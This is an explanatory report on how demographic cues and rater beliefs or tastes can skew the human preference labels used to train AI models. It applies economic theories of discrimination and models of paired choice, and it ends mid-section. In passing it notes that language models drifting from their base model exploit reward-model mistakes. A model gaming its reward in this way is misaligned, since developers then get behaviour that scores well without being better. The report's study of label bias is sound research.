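# Statistical Discrimination and Demographic Skew in the Human Preference Labels Used to Train AI Models

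## How preference labels are made and where a group can enter them

A preference label records which of two AI responses to the same prompt a human rater chose. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect many of these labels and use them to teach a model which answers people prefer. The rater, usually a paid worker, may choose a response because it is sounder or because of a wrong belief about the sort of person who writes in a certain way, and the label doesn't show which.

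Statistical discrimination, which economists have studied for decades, is treating individuals differently by using beliefs about their group to fill in missing information about them. The theory implies that gaps between groups should widen as quality becomes harder to judge. Raters often compare texts whose quality is hard to judge, so the theory might predict which preference labels are skewed by demographic group. Whether it does depends on how developers obtain the labels, who the raters are, and where in a comparison a group can appear.

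### From a choice to a trained model

Training on preference labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides it into three steps. First, developers take a model trained to predict the next word in a vast body of text and fine-tune it on good example answers so that it follows instructions. These examples are expensive, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is often no single correct answer. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, so in the second step raters compare responses, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Third, developers adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. A penalty keeps it close to the fine-tuned model from the first step,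 because a model that drifts too far tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

One example in the survey comes from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, perhaps because it was accurate or perhaps because it was longer and more careful, but we can't determine the reason from the label.

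To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt *x* and responses *A* and *B* with scores *r*, the chance that a rater picks *A* is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

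The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. The formula also has no term for the reason behind a choice. Suppose that responses with some group cue (a name, a stated identity, a dialect, or anything else that suggests a demographic group) win only 45 percent of the time against equally good responses without it. That 5-percentage-point departure from an even split is label skew. A reward model flexible enough to pick up the cue would score those responses about 0.2 points lower, and the last step of training would steer the language model away from producing them.

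### Who the raters are

The early projects published some demographic information about their raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a survey of the people who compared summaries, which found a range of nationalities and ethnicities, with American and White the most common. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made the three-step method standard, had a different workforce. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of the public documentation of six model families, lists 40 contractors for InstructGPT, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. About 53 percent were in Southeast Asia and 17 percent in the United States; three quarters were under 35, and about 90 percent had an undergraduate or master's degree. These percentages may rest on very few people, because the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions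 with human feedback* (2022), reports only 19 respondents to the satisfaction survey sent out with the demographic one.

Anthropic's raters that year all lived in the United States, and 68 percent were White. So two leading developers using much the same method got their labels from very different people.

Developers have published little about their raters since 2022. Chalkidis found no further information about them in OpenAI's documents from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Anthropic's later documents mention data work platforms that engage and manage the workers. Google's first Gemini report mentions attention to gender presentation, age and ethnicity in "certain" data projects, which may or may not include preference labels. Information remains scarce in 2026. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, that professional workforces produce the data for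 the most popular models, and that no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

Public datasets describe their raters more fully. The fullest recent description of a large pool is in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which covers a set of some 40,000 comparisons from NVIDIA and reports over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed work experience in software engineering. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and each wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could search the internet but could not use a language model.

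Another dataset, Community Alignment, has 3,603 raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the vendor paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country, and their instructions were to follow their own opinions rather than an outside rubric.

A count of countries leaves out differences in race, dialect and class within each country. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) also point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the datasets outsiders can analyse do not reliably identify which rater produced which label.

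### What is left for people to judge

No rater is needed for tasks whose answers a test can show to be right or wrong, such as arithmetic or a computer program that comes with tests. For these tasks developers increasingly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains that a verification function replaces the reward model used in RLHF, and the language model earns a reward only for a correct response. The function may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, and for a program it runs the tests. Such a check has fewer flaws for a language model to exploit than a learned score does. The method does not carry over to tasks that are not easy to verify.

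Both kinds of reward can appear in a single training run. In experiments from May 2026, *Where and What to Reward?* uses equal numbers of mathematics and chat prompts. A verifier scores the mathematics and a reward model scores the chat, with the reward model's scores divided by 20 to bring them near the verifier's scale. Wang and colleagues observe that projects that train on rule-based rewards in mathematics, logic and competitive programming still stress the need for human feedback where correctness is hard to verify, such as in writing an engaging story. A developer who wants preference pairs in mathematics can make them by matching a correct solution with an incorrect one.

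Human labels now seem to be concentrated, though not entirely, where evaluators have the most discretion, meaning room to reach different verdicts on the same work because the criteria are loose or quality is hard to observe. In HelpSteer3-Preference, 12.2 percent of the comparisons concern science and mathematics and 21.9 percent concern code, so about a third of the set comes from fields where many answers can be checked. Some judgements in that third still involve discretion. For example, the guidelines asked raters of code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style, which unit tests can't determine.

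Wang and colleagues also filtered out disagreement. For each pair, they kept the three judgements that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that some raters had missed something important. The most contested comparisons, where raters' discretion might matter most, therefore never reached the reward model. Agreement between raters, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.896 for general prompts and 0.897 for code. Because these figures were computed after filtering, they are not evidence that general prompts leave raters no more latitude than code does.

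AI models have taken over part of the open-ended work. In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course on these methods, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs between one and ten dollars or more, and an AI-generated one less than a cent. Leading developers nevertheless treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and some research favours sending hard items to people and the rest to AI. Hard items need not be open-ended, however. No study has mapped the balance between human and AI labels across all domains, so the share of human labels that goes to high-discretion tasks is unknown outside the companies. My reading of the evidence would be wrong for a frontier developer that buys mostly expert labels on difficult code, for instance, and no public evidence rules out such a developer.

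### Where a group can appear

Raters from different groups may choose differently between the same two responses. This rater-group difference can arise even if neither the prompt nor the responses mention a group.

The prompt may also indicate the user's demographic group. Someone asking for career advice might mention being a Muslim woman, or write in African American English. A response may also suggest a group through its dialect or the names of people in a story. If the group suggested by the prompt or response changes the label, the result is target-group bias, whoever the rater is.

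A cue in the prompt, unlike a cue in one response, applies to both sides of the comparison. If a rater thinks less of the user and marks both responses down equally, the penalty cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The user's identity can affect the label only by changing which response looks better for that user, for example if the rater assumes that this user needs the simpler explanation. There is some reason to expect this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues in which responses that matched the user's views were more likely to win. A rater who guesses a user's views from the user's group could produce the same pattern even if the user hasn't stated any view.

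In some datasets the rater and the user are the same person, and in others they are different people. Anthropic's early raters wrote their own messages and then chose between two replies. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged replies to prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted. When the rater is also the user, the rater's group is always the user's group, so an analyst cannot separate their effects.

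A group cue in an AI response differs from one in a job application. An employer who sees an applicant's name may form a belief about that person's ability, but an AI response usually has no human author who belongs to a group. If one of two responses is in African American English, the dialect therefore carries no information about a writer's schooling or skill. A rater might still apply a habit formed on human texts and take the dialect as a sign of weaker content. Alternatively, the rater might think the dialect does not suit the user, or might simply dislike it. Only the first of these reactions resembles statistical discrimination as economists describe it, in which a belief about a group substitutes for missing information about quality.

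Some preference data is an exception because people wrote the texts being compared. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic's early reward models were first trained on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, with the sites' own voting as the signal of preference. A voter could hold beliefs about the people who wrote those texts.

### Two meanings of "subjective"

People call a judgement subjective for two different reasons, and the theory of statistical discrimination fits only one of them well. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) contrast a radiologist looking for a tumour with a person rating jokes. The tumour is either there or not, and a biopsy may later show which, so disagreement between radiologists is noise around a truth they cannot see well. Humour has no such underlying truth, so when two people disagree about a joke, both ratings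 can be valid.

In some preference comparisons, one response is better but the difference is hard to see, as when a rater compares two answers about a rare disease or two long programs without tests. Other comparisons may have no right answer, such as a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, an example from Lambert's *Lecture 8*. Many comparisons mix the two, since one response can be more accurate and the other kinder.

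A group difference means different things for questions of fact and questions of taste. If two groups of raters disagree on average about which medical answer is correct, at least one group is making mistakes, and better information should narrow the gap. If they disagree about how formal a chatbot should be, the gap may be a legitimate difference in preference that more information would not and should not remove. A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot represent such a difference. If 70 percent of raters prefer a formal response and 30 percent an informal one, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the formal response a lead of about 0.85 points, and training then pushes the language model towards formality for everyone, including users who prefer informality.

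Dataset builders treat disagreement among raters differently, often without much argument for their choice. Some drop the pairs on which raters disagree, treating disagreement as a defect in the label. Others, such as the Community Alignment project, ask raters for their individual opinion and treat disagreement as the thing to measure. The task does not always dictate the choice. Resnick and colleagues give the example of moderators deciding whether a post is "dehumanizing". A platform can hold that its policy fixes one correct answer for every post, or that a post is more dehumanizing the more people find it so.

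A group cue can affect a preference label through legitimate taste or through an error about quality. For example, a rater may reject the more accurate of two explanations of a tax rule because its dialect makes the content seem less reliable, which is an error about quality. Another rater may recognise that the explanation is more accurate and still prefer to read the other one. Both raters give the same label, so telling them apart would require an experiment that varies what they know about the accuracy of each answer.

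## Why group gaps should grow when quality is hard to see

As with preference labels, an observer can't tell from a hiring decision alone why it was made. One employer may reject a Black applicant because they dislike working with Black people. Another, who has no such dislike, may believe that Black applicants are less productive on average and reject the same applicant because the application contains too little information to outweigh that belief.

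The first motive is taste-based discrimination, which means treating people differently because the evaluator likes or dislikes their group, regardless of what the evaluator knows about their quality. Gary Becker built an economic theory on it in 1957. The second motive is statistical discrimination, and economists developed its theory in the early 1970s.

### A noisy test and a group average

Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, compares the employer to a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule never to eat at the hotel. The traveller will sometimes miss a better dinner, but the rule makes sense if finding out about restaurants is expensive and the traveller believes the hotel's is the worse choice at least half the time. Similarly, an employer who finds it costly to learn about each applicant may use race or sex as a stand-in for the missing information.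 Phelps had in mind "liberal" employers, who have no distaste for hiring anyone.

In the formal version, an applicant takes a test whose score equals the applicant's true qualification plus a random error. The employer's best estimate of the qualification is a weighted average of the score and the average for the applicant's group:

$$\text{estimate} = (1-\gamma)\times\text{group average} + \gamma\times\text{score}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\text{variance of true qualification}}{\text{variance of true qualification} + \text{variance of error}}$$

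The weight γ is the reliability of the test. It is close to 1 if the test has little error and close to 0 if the score is mostly noise.

Suppose an employer believes one group averages 60 and another 50, and an applicant from each group scores 70 on a test. If the test's reliability is 0.9, the employer estimates their quality at 69 and 68. At a reliability of 0.5, the estimates are 65 and 60, and at 0.1 they are 61 and 52. The gap between two people with the same score grows from 1 point to 5 to 9, although the employer's beliefs about the groups stay the same. A test with zero reliability would widen the gap to its maximum of 10 points, the full difference between the believed averages.

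Phelps mentioned in a footnote that the Boston Symphony Orchestra auditioned candidates behind an opaque screen. An employer who can't see an applicant's group has to pull every estimate towards the same average, so this gap disappears even if the test stays noisy. Phelps did not claim to know whether most discrimination is statistical, but added that statistical discrimination is no less damaging to its victims.

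### A test that is noisier for one group

In a short final case, Phelps also considered a test that measures one group less accurately than another. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, found this assumption realistic, citing evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less well for Black students than for white students.

Now suppose the employer believes both groups average 50, but the test has a reliability of 0.8 for one group and 0.5 for the other. Two applicants who score 70, one from each group, get estimates of 66 and 60. Two who score 30 get 34 and 40. The less reliable test pulls its group's estimates closer to 50, which hurts high scorers and helps low scorers. The average estimate is the same for both groups.

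Aigner and Cain describe two ways in which unequal noise could still leave one group worse off on average. First, employers who dislike risk may pay less for workers they are less sure about, although Aigner and Cain doubted that this could explain pay gaps of perhaps 10 to 30 percent at the same level of schooling. The second way is selection. If the employer hires only people with an estimate above 62, the applicant at 66 gets a job and the applicant at 60 does not. Weak applicants no longer benefit from the noise, because they aren't hired.

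*Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) summarises Cornell and Welch's model, which shows how large the effect of selection can become. In the model, employers receive more signals about members of one group. As the number of candidates for each opening rises, the probability that this group fills every opening approaches one.

Unequal noise does not, however, produce gaps that grow steadily as quality becomes harder to see. Let true quality have a variance of 1 in both groups, let the averages be equal, and let the variance of the error be four times as large for one group. For people whose quality is one standard deviation above average, the gap between the groups' estimates is then:

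- 0.12 if the error variances are 0.05 and 0.2
- 0.33 if they are 0.5 and 2
- 0.12 again if they are 5 and 20

A very clear test shows each person's merit, while a very poor one leaves the employer to rely on the group average, which is the same for both groups. The prediction that gaps grow with discretion therefore depends on the employer believing that the averages differ.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

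Phelps took that belief as given. *The Theory of Discrimination*, Arrow's 1971 working paper (published in 1973), showed how the averages could come to differ between groups that start out identical. Fang and Moro list the theory's three ingredients: employers can see a worker's race for free, they must pay to learn the worker's true productivity, and they have a preconception of how productivity varies within each group. Workers choose whether to acquire a skill. If employers expect few members of a group to have it, members of that group can expect a smaller reward for acquiring it, so fewer of them do, which confirms the employers' expectation.

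*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) applied this idea to promotion. Employers see each worker's group and a noisy test result, and they require a higher result from members of groups in which they believe skill is less common. Suppose an employer gains as much from promoting a skilled worker as it loses from promoting an unskilled one. If it believes that two thirds of a group are skilled, it will promote a member even on a result that is twice as likely to come from an unskilled worker as from a skilled one. If it believes that only one third are skilled, it will require a result that is at least twice as likely to come from a skilled worker as from an unskilled one. The required result affects how many workers find it worthwhile to become skilled, so two groups with the same abilities and training costs can end up with different shares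 of skilled workers, each confirming what employers believe.

The self-fulfilling part of this theory applies less to a rater judging a single pair of texts, because an AI response can't choose whether to acquire skills. The idea of a higher bar still applies, because a belief about a group can change how much evidence an evaluator demands before calling something good.

### Belief and taste in one equation

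*The Dynamics of Discrimination* (Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg, 2019) includes both motives in one model, so we can compare how each varies with discretion. The groups it studies are men and women.

Each worker has a fixed ability that nobody can observe. Within each group, ability is normally distributed around the group's average. The quality of a piece of work equals the worker's ability plus a random shock, since able people sometimes do poor work. The evaluator sees only a signal of quality, which equals the quality plus a second random error.

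The evaluator then reports an assessment, aiming for the work's true quality if the worker is a man and the true quality minus an amount *c* if the worker is a woman. A positive *c* is a taste against women's work, and it applies whatever the work's quality. The penalty for missing the target is the square of the distance from it, so the best assessment is the expected quality, minus *c* if the worker is a woman.

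To find the expected quality, the evaluator combines a prior belief with the signal. Before looking at the work, the evaluator expects it to match the believed average of the worker's group. Actual quality can differ from that average because of the worker's ability and because of the shock, so the variance of the prior is the sum of those two variances. Precision is one divided by variance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, weights the prior and the signal by their precisions:

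$$\text{assessment} = \frac{\tau_q\,\hat{\mu}_g + \tau_\eta\, s}{\tau_q + \tau_\eta} - c_g$$

Here μ̂ is the believed average of group *g*, *s* is the signal, τ_q is the precision of the prior on quality, and τ_η is the precision of the signal. The taste term is zero for men and *c* for women. Signal precision represents evaluative discretion in the model, with low precision meaning a lot of discretion.

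Now take a man and a woman whose work gives the same signal, and subtract the woman's assessment from the man's. The signal appears in both and cancels, which leaves the gap *D*:

$$D = \frac{\tau_q}{\tau_q + \tau_\eta}\,\big(\hat{\mu}_M - \hat{\mu}_F\big) + c$$

The gap does not depend on the signal, so it is the same for good work and bad work. It is also the average gap between men's and women's work of equal true quality, because errors in the signal average to zero for both groups.

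In this example, ability and the random shock each have a variance of 0.5, so the prior has a variance and a precision of 1. The evaluator believes that men's work averages 6 and women's 5, and has no taste against either group. A man and a woman each produce a signal of 7. If signal precision is 1, the evaluator gives the prior and the signal equal weight and assesses the man's work at 6.5 and the woman's at 6.0. If signal precision is 4, the assessments are 6.8 and 6.6. The table adds other levels of precision and two other evaluators. One believes the averages are equal but has a taste *c* of 0.2, and the other has the same taste and also believes that men's average is higher.

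| Signal precision | Weight on the group belief | Gap from belief alone | Gap from taste alone | Gap from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Bohren and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that if the evaluator believes men's work is better on average, the gap shrinks as signal precision rises. If the evaluator has only a taste for discrimination, the gap is the same at every level of precision. Once quality is perfectly visible, any remaining gap must therefore come from taste.

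The size of the gap depends on how precise the signal is relative to the prior. If quality varies widely within each group, the prior is weak and even a rough signal can outweigh it. An evaluator who thinks the members of a group are much alike will stay close to the group average despite fairly good evidence about an individual.

The theory also does not predict which group loses. An evaluator who believes that women's work is better will favour women, most of all where quality is hardest to see. Onuchic (2023) observes in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* that economic theory does little to explain which groups people discriminate against, or why some identities matter to them and others don't.

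### Why one gap cannot reveal its cause

In the table, when signal precision is 4, belief alone and taste alone each produce a gap of 0.20, so an observer who sees only that gap can't tell which evaluator produced it. More generally, Bohren and colleagues show that for any evaluator who believes that men do better work, there is another who lacks that belief but has a taste of just the right strength to give exactly the same assessments.

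Measuring the gap again at a different signal precision can separate the effect of taste from that of the group belief. Suppose the gap is 0.7 when signal precision is 1, and 0.4 when it is 4. The weight on the group belief falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so both the weight and the gap fall by 0.3. The believed difference between the group averages must then be 1 point, and taste accounts for the remaining 0.2 of each gap.

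This calculation requires that only signal precision changed between the two measurements. Often more changes, because the easiest way to vary precision is to switch tasks. An evaluator may believe that one group writes worse essays but equally good computer code. The gap would then be larger for essays even if essays were as easy to judge as code. An evaluator's taste for or against a group can also differ between tasks. Bohren and colleagues took the same risk when they tested the model on an online mathematics forum, because they compared questions, which users judge by loose criteria, with answers, which are right or wrong. An experiment would be more convincing if it kept the task fixed and varied only how much evaluators know about quality.

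A gap of zero is also ambiguous. Suppose an evaluator has a taste of 0.2 against women's work but believes it is 1 point better on average. In the example above, this evaluator would favour women by 0.3 when signal precision is 1, favour neither sex when it is 4, and favour men by 0.15 when it is 19. A pool of evaluators can also show no gap, since the average gap depends on their average belief and average taste. If half of them believe that men do better work and the other half believe the opposite just as strongly, their gaps may cancel out even though every evaluator discriminates.

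### Accurate and inaccurate beliefs

The equation for the gap uses the group averages that the evaluator believes to be true, whether or not they are. A false belief therefore produces the same gap as a true one, and in both cases the gap shrinks in the same way when the signal improves. Varying evaluators' discretion can separate belief from taste, but it can't show whether the belief is accurate.

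Writers on discrimination disagree about whether acting on a false belief counts as statistical discrimination. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) reserves the term for beliefs that reflect the actual distributions in each group, and treats discrimination that stems from prejudiced stereotypes as indistinguishable from explicit prejudice. Bohren, Haggag, Imas and Pope have instead proposed dividing statistical discrimination into accurate and inaccurate kinds. Their division suits a study of discretion better because a person who acts on a stereotype, even if it originated in hostility, will respond to better information about the individual, while a person who acts on pure dislike will not. Researchers who classed the two together would lose the difference that Proposition 1 allows them to detect.

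Whether the gap is an error also depends on whether the belief is accurate. The evaluator in the earlier example believes that men's work averages 6 and women's 5, and has a signal precision of 1. If women's work actually averages 6, the evaluator underrates it by half a point on average. If it does average 5, the evaluator's assessments of women's work are right on average, and ignoring group membership would lead to larger errors overall.

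But even accurate beliefs are unfair to individuals. On average, a man whose work has a true quality of 6 receives an assessment of 6.0, while a woman whose work is equally good receives 5.5. Aigner and Cain did not consider this economic discrimination, since each group as a whole earns what it produces, but they still called the inequality "profoundly disturbing". Label skew concerns how equally good responses are labeled, so an accurate belief about group averages can cause it too.

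An evaluator's belief about a group of job applicants is accurate if it matches the average for applicants in that group. For an AI response in African American English, the relevant average is the average quality of language models' responses in that dialect, so even a true belief about people who speak it would be about the wrong population.

Aigner and Cain doubted that false beliefs could last. They argued that an employer who wrongly thinks white workers are more productive will overpay them and lose business to competitors who make smaller mistakes. They conceded that this argument fails if all current and potential employers make the same error. Ruzzier and Woo (2023) add that employers with confirmation bias never fully correct their false beliefs, because they read new evidence as support for what they already think. Raters of AI responses have even less reason to correct a false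 belief. No competitor drives a mistaken rater out of business, and a rater who chooses the worse of two answers about a rare disease may never learn of the mistake.

The full model of Bohren and colleagues includes a way to detect false beliefs from the evaluations a worker has received. If early evaluators underrated women, a woman with the same record as a man must have done better work to earn it. A later evaluator who realises this may rate her above him. When all evaluators share correct beliefs and know that they do, similar records narrow the gap but never reverse it, so a reversal is evidence that some evaluators held false beliefs. The test needs a visible record, which an AI response in a comparison normally lacks. It would be more practical to ask raters how good they expect responses with a given cue to be, and to compare their guesses with measured quality.

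### Other reasons for larger gaps under discretion

Proposition 1 assumes that a taste affects ratings equally in every task. That assumption fails if evaluators want to hide their tastes. Marking a correct answer as wrong is plainly unfair, but it is hard to show that calling a question "uninteresting" is unfair. An evaluator who dislikes a group may therefore hold back where the criteria are clear and act on the dislike where they are loose. In the equation, *c* would then rise with discretion and produce the same pattern that the theory attributes to belief.

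Bohren and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely on the forum they studied. Voters there are anonymous, and most of the discrimination consisted of withholding upvotes, which is less conspicuous than downvoting. But even anonymous voters may want to avoid seeing themselves as prejudiced. The National Research Council describes a subtle prejudice in people who sincerely reject racism but still hold racially biased associations, often unknowingly. Such people might discriminate only when they can find another explanation for their choice.

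An experimenter could try to separate hidden taste from statistical discrimination by privately telling evaluators how good each piece of work is while leaving the official criteria loose. Evaluators who had relied on a belief about the group would no longer need it. Those hiding a taste from others could still use the loose criteria as an excuse, so their gap should persist. The test is weaker for people who hide the taste from themselves, because clear information may remove their excuse too. Changing who will see the verdict while keeping the information the same would help identify concern about reputation. Even then, a smaller gap would not prove a taste, since people may also be embarrassed to be caught using a stereotype.

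Loose criteria can also let an evaluator choose the standard after seeing the candidates. Suppose one essay scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, and another scores 5 for accuracy and 9 for clarity. With equal weights they tie at 7. An evaluator who gives accuracy 60 percent of the weight will score them 7.4 and 6.6, and one who gives clarity 60 percent will reverse the order. An evaluator who wants a member of a particular group to win can pick the weights that produce that result, and may sincerely come to believe they are the right ones.

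In this case the evaluator sees both essays clearly but is unsure how much each quality should count, so better information about the essays would not close the gap. Asking the evaluator to set the weights before learning each writer's group would close it. But setting the weights first would do little about statistical discrimination if accuracy and clarity were themselves hard to judge. Bohren and colleagues treat both vague criteria and poor information as low signal precision. A study that replaces a loose instruction with a detailed rubric may change both at once.

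Evaluators may also give groups unequal attention. In the models so far, the signal has a fixed precision, but a real evaluator decides how carefully to read. Onuchic describes models in which employers can learn as much as they like about a worker but learning takes effort, and reports that Bartoš and colleagues found this can amplify existing differences in quality between groups. An evaluator who plans to accept only a few candidates gains little from closely reading an application that seems likely to fail, and may skim it if the group cue alone makes failure seem likely. Skimming is more tempting when judging quality takes effort, as with a long program without tests, than when a glance at the final answer is enough.

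In the earlier example, the evaluator believes that men's work averages 6 and women's 5, and both workers produce a signal of 7. If the evaluator reads the man's work closely, with a precision of 4, and skims the woman's, with a precision of 1, the assessments are 6.8 and 6.0. That gap of 0.8 compares with 0.5 if the evaluator skims both pieces and 0.2 if the evaluator reads both closely.

Unequal attention is closer to statistical discrimination than hidden taste or a convenient choice of criteria is, because it starts from a belief about groups. But it needs a different remedy, since supplying more information about the work doesn't help if the evaluator doesn't read it. Researchers can look for unequal attention by recording how long evaluators spend on each text or which parts they open. They could also require evaluators to read both texts in full before judging them. In the example,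 that would cut the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 would come from the ordinary weight evaluators give to the group belief.

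## What the theory predicts for paired comparisons of AI responses

Bohren and colleagues modelled an evaluator who scores one piece of work at a time. A rater of AI responses usually sees two and has to pick one, which changes some of the theory's predictions. The formulas below extend the model to this forced choice. They are original to this report, although the approach resembles the "Bayesian probit" that Natenzon (2019) introduced in *Random Choice and Learning* to describe choices by someone with imperfect information about the options.

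The rater starts with an expected quality for each response, sees a noisy signal of its true quality, and combines the two by Bayes' rule as before. The rater then picks the response with the higher assessed quality. In every example the prior precision τ_q is 1, so one unit of quality is one standard deviation of the rater's prior.

### Beliefs about the user

Suppose the prompt is in African American English and the rater expects worse answers in conversations with users who write that way. Let *b* be the amount by which this belief changes the expected quality of a response. Both responses answer the same prompt, so *b* applies to both, and the difference between the two assessments is

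$$v_A - v_B = \frac{\tau_q\big[(\hat{\mu}_A + b) - (\hat{\mu}_B + b)\big] + \tau_\eta\,(s_A - s_B)}{\tau_q + \tau_\eta}$$

The two *b*'s cancel, however large the belief and however poor the signals, just as an equal penalty for disliking the user does.

Absolute ratings don't have this protection. If a rater would have given two responses 3.2 and 2.7 but takes 0.3 off each because of who the user seems to be, the same response still wins, but a developer who keeps only responses rated 3 or higher will now discard both. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) makes a similar point about reward models. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to one prompt can change which responses a developer selects from a pool of many prompts. One of the paper's experiments subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, then kept the top 30 percent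 of the pool. This changed no ranking within a prompt, but across six reward models it changed between 23 and 50 percent of the selected responses and lowered the selected set's average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The experiment didn't involve demographic groups, but a penalty on one group's prompts would affect selection through the same arithmetic.

The exception is a belief about what suits the user, because it raises the expected quality of only one response. A rater might assume, for example, that the user needs the simpler explanation. Such a belief should matter less when the rater has better information about the user, such as a mention in the prompt that the user is a tax accountant.

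### How far a belief tilts the choice

A belief also survives when the group cue is in only one response. Take two equally good explanations of a tax rule, one in standard American English and one in African American English, and a rater who expects the standard one to be better by an amount *d*. The rater picks it whenever

$$\tau_q d + \tau_\eta\,(s_A - s_B) > 0$$

Because the explanations are equally good, their signals differ only through two independent errors. The difference between the signals is therefore normally distributed around zero with variance 2/τ_η, and the favoured response wins with probability

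$$P(\text{favoured response wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_q\, d}{\sqrt{2\tau_\eta}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Zero gives 50 percent and one gives about 84 percent.

Lower precision has two opposing effects in this formula. It makes the signals scatter more, which alone would bring the choice closer to a coin toss, and it makes the rater rely more on the belief. The second effect is stronger. When precision falls to a quarter of its former level, the scatter doubles but the weight of the belief relative to the signals quadruples, so the number inside Φ doubles.

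When *d* is 0.2 standard deviations, the favoured response wins 52.8 percent of the time at a precision of 4, 55.6 percent at 1 and 61.1 percent at 0.25. A reward model that fitted these choices exactly would score that response 0.11, 0.23 and 0.45 points higher, respectively, on the Bradley-Terry scale.

These leads are small, but later training can enlarge their effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that when developers optimise a language model fully against a reward model, a shift of Δr in the score difference between two responses multiplies the odds of the model producing one rather than the other by exp(Δr/λ). Here λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A lead of 0.23 multiplies the odds by about 1.6 if λ is 0.5, and by almost 10 if λ is 0.1. Collecting more labels doesn't remove the shift. If a fifth of raters hold the belief and the rest are neutral,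 the favoured response wins 51.1 percent of the time at a precision of 1, whether developers collect a thousand labels or a million.

### Why taste behaves differently in a choice

Now consider a rater who expects the same quality from both explanations but dislikes reading African American English, and so subtracts *c* from that response's assessment. The other response wins with probability

$$P(\text{favoured response wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,(\tau_q + \tau_\eta)}{\sqrt{2\tau_\eta}}\right)$$

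The table compares this rater, with a *c* of 0.1, with the one who holds a belief of 0.2.

| Signal precision | Win rate from belief | Bradley-Terry lead | Win rate from taste | Bradley-Terry lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61.1% | 0.45 | 57.0% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 0.23 | 55.6% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 52.8% | 0.11 | 57.0% | 0.28 |
| 19 | 51.3% | 0.05 | 62.7% | 0.52 |
| Perfect | 50% | 0 | 100% | No limit |

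The economists' result that a taste produces the same gap at every level of precision holds for scores but not for win rates. The taste always lowers the assessment by 0.1, but its effect on win rates depends on how much the two assessments differ for other reasons, which changes with precision. When the signals are very clear, the rater can see that the responses are equally good, so even a slight dislike determines the choice. When the signals are very poor, the rater falls back on the same expected quality for both, so the assessments are again close and a slight dislike is again enough. The effect is weakest between these extremes, when the signals are as precise as the prior.

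An unbiased win rate on clear tasks would be good evidence against taste, provided the responses really were equally good, but a constant win rate is not the mark of taste. A rater with both the belief and the taste picks the favoured response 61.1 percent of the time at a precision of 1 and 59.8 percent at a precision of 4. Information matters more than this small change suggests, because as precision rises the belief has less effect and the taste has more.

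The analyst can separate the two, but only if the precision is known. It can be estimated from how often raters choose the better of two responses without any group cue. If one response is better by a full unit, it should win 76 percent of the time at a precision of 1 and 92 percent at 4. The analyst can then convert each win rate in the cue experiment into standard deviations and multiply by √(2τ_η), which gives τ_q*d* + *c*(τ_q + τ_η). In the example, this is 0.4 at the lower precision and 0.7 at the higher one. The difference of 0.3 must be three times *c*, so *c* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.2. Real estimates would be much rougher, since small errors in a win rate near 50 percent become large errors in *c* and *d*.

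### Right answers paired with wrong ones

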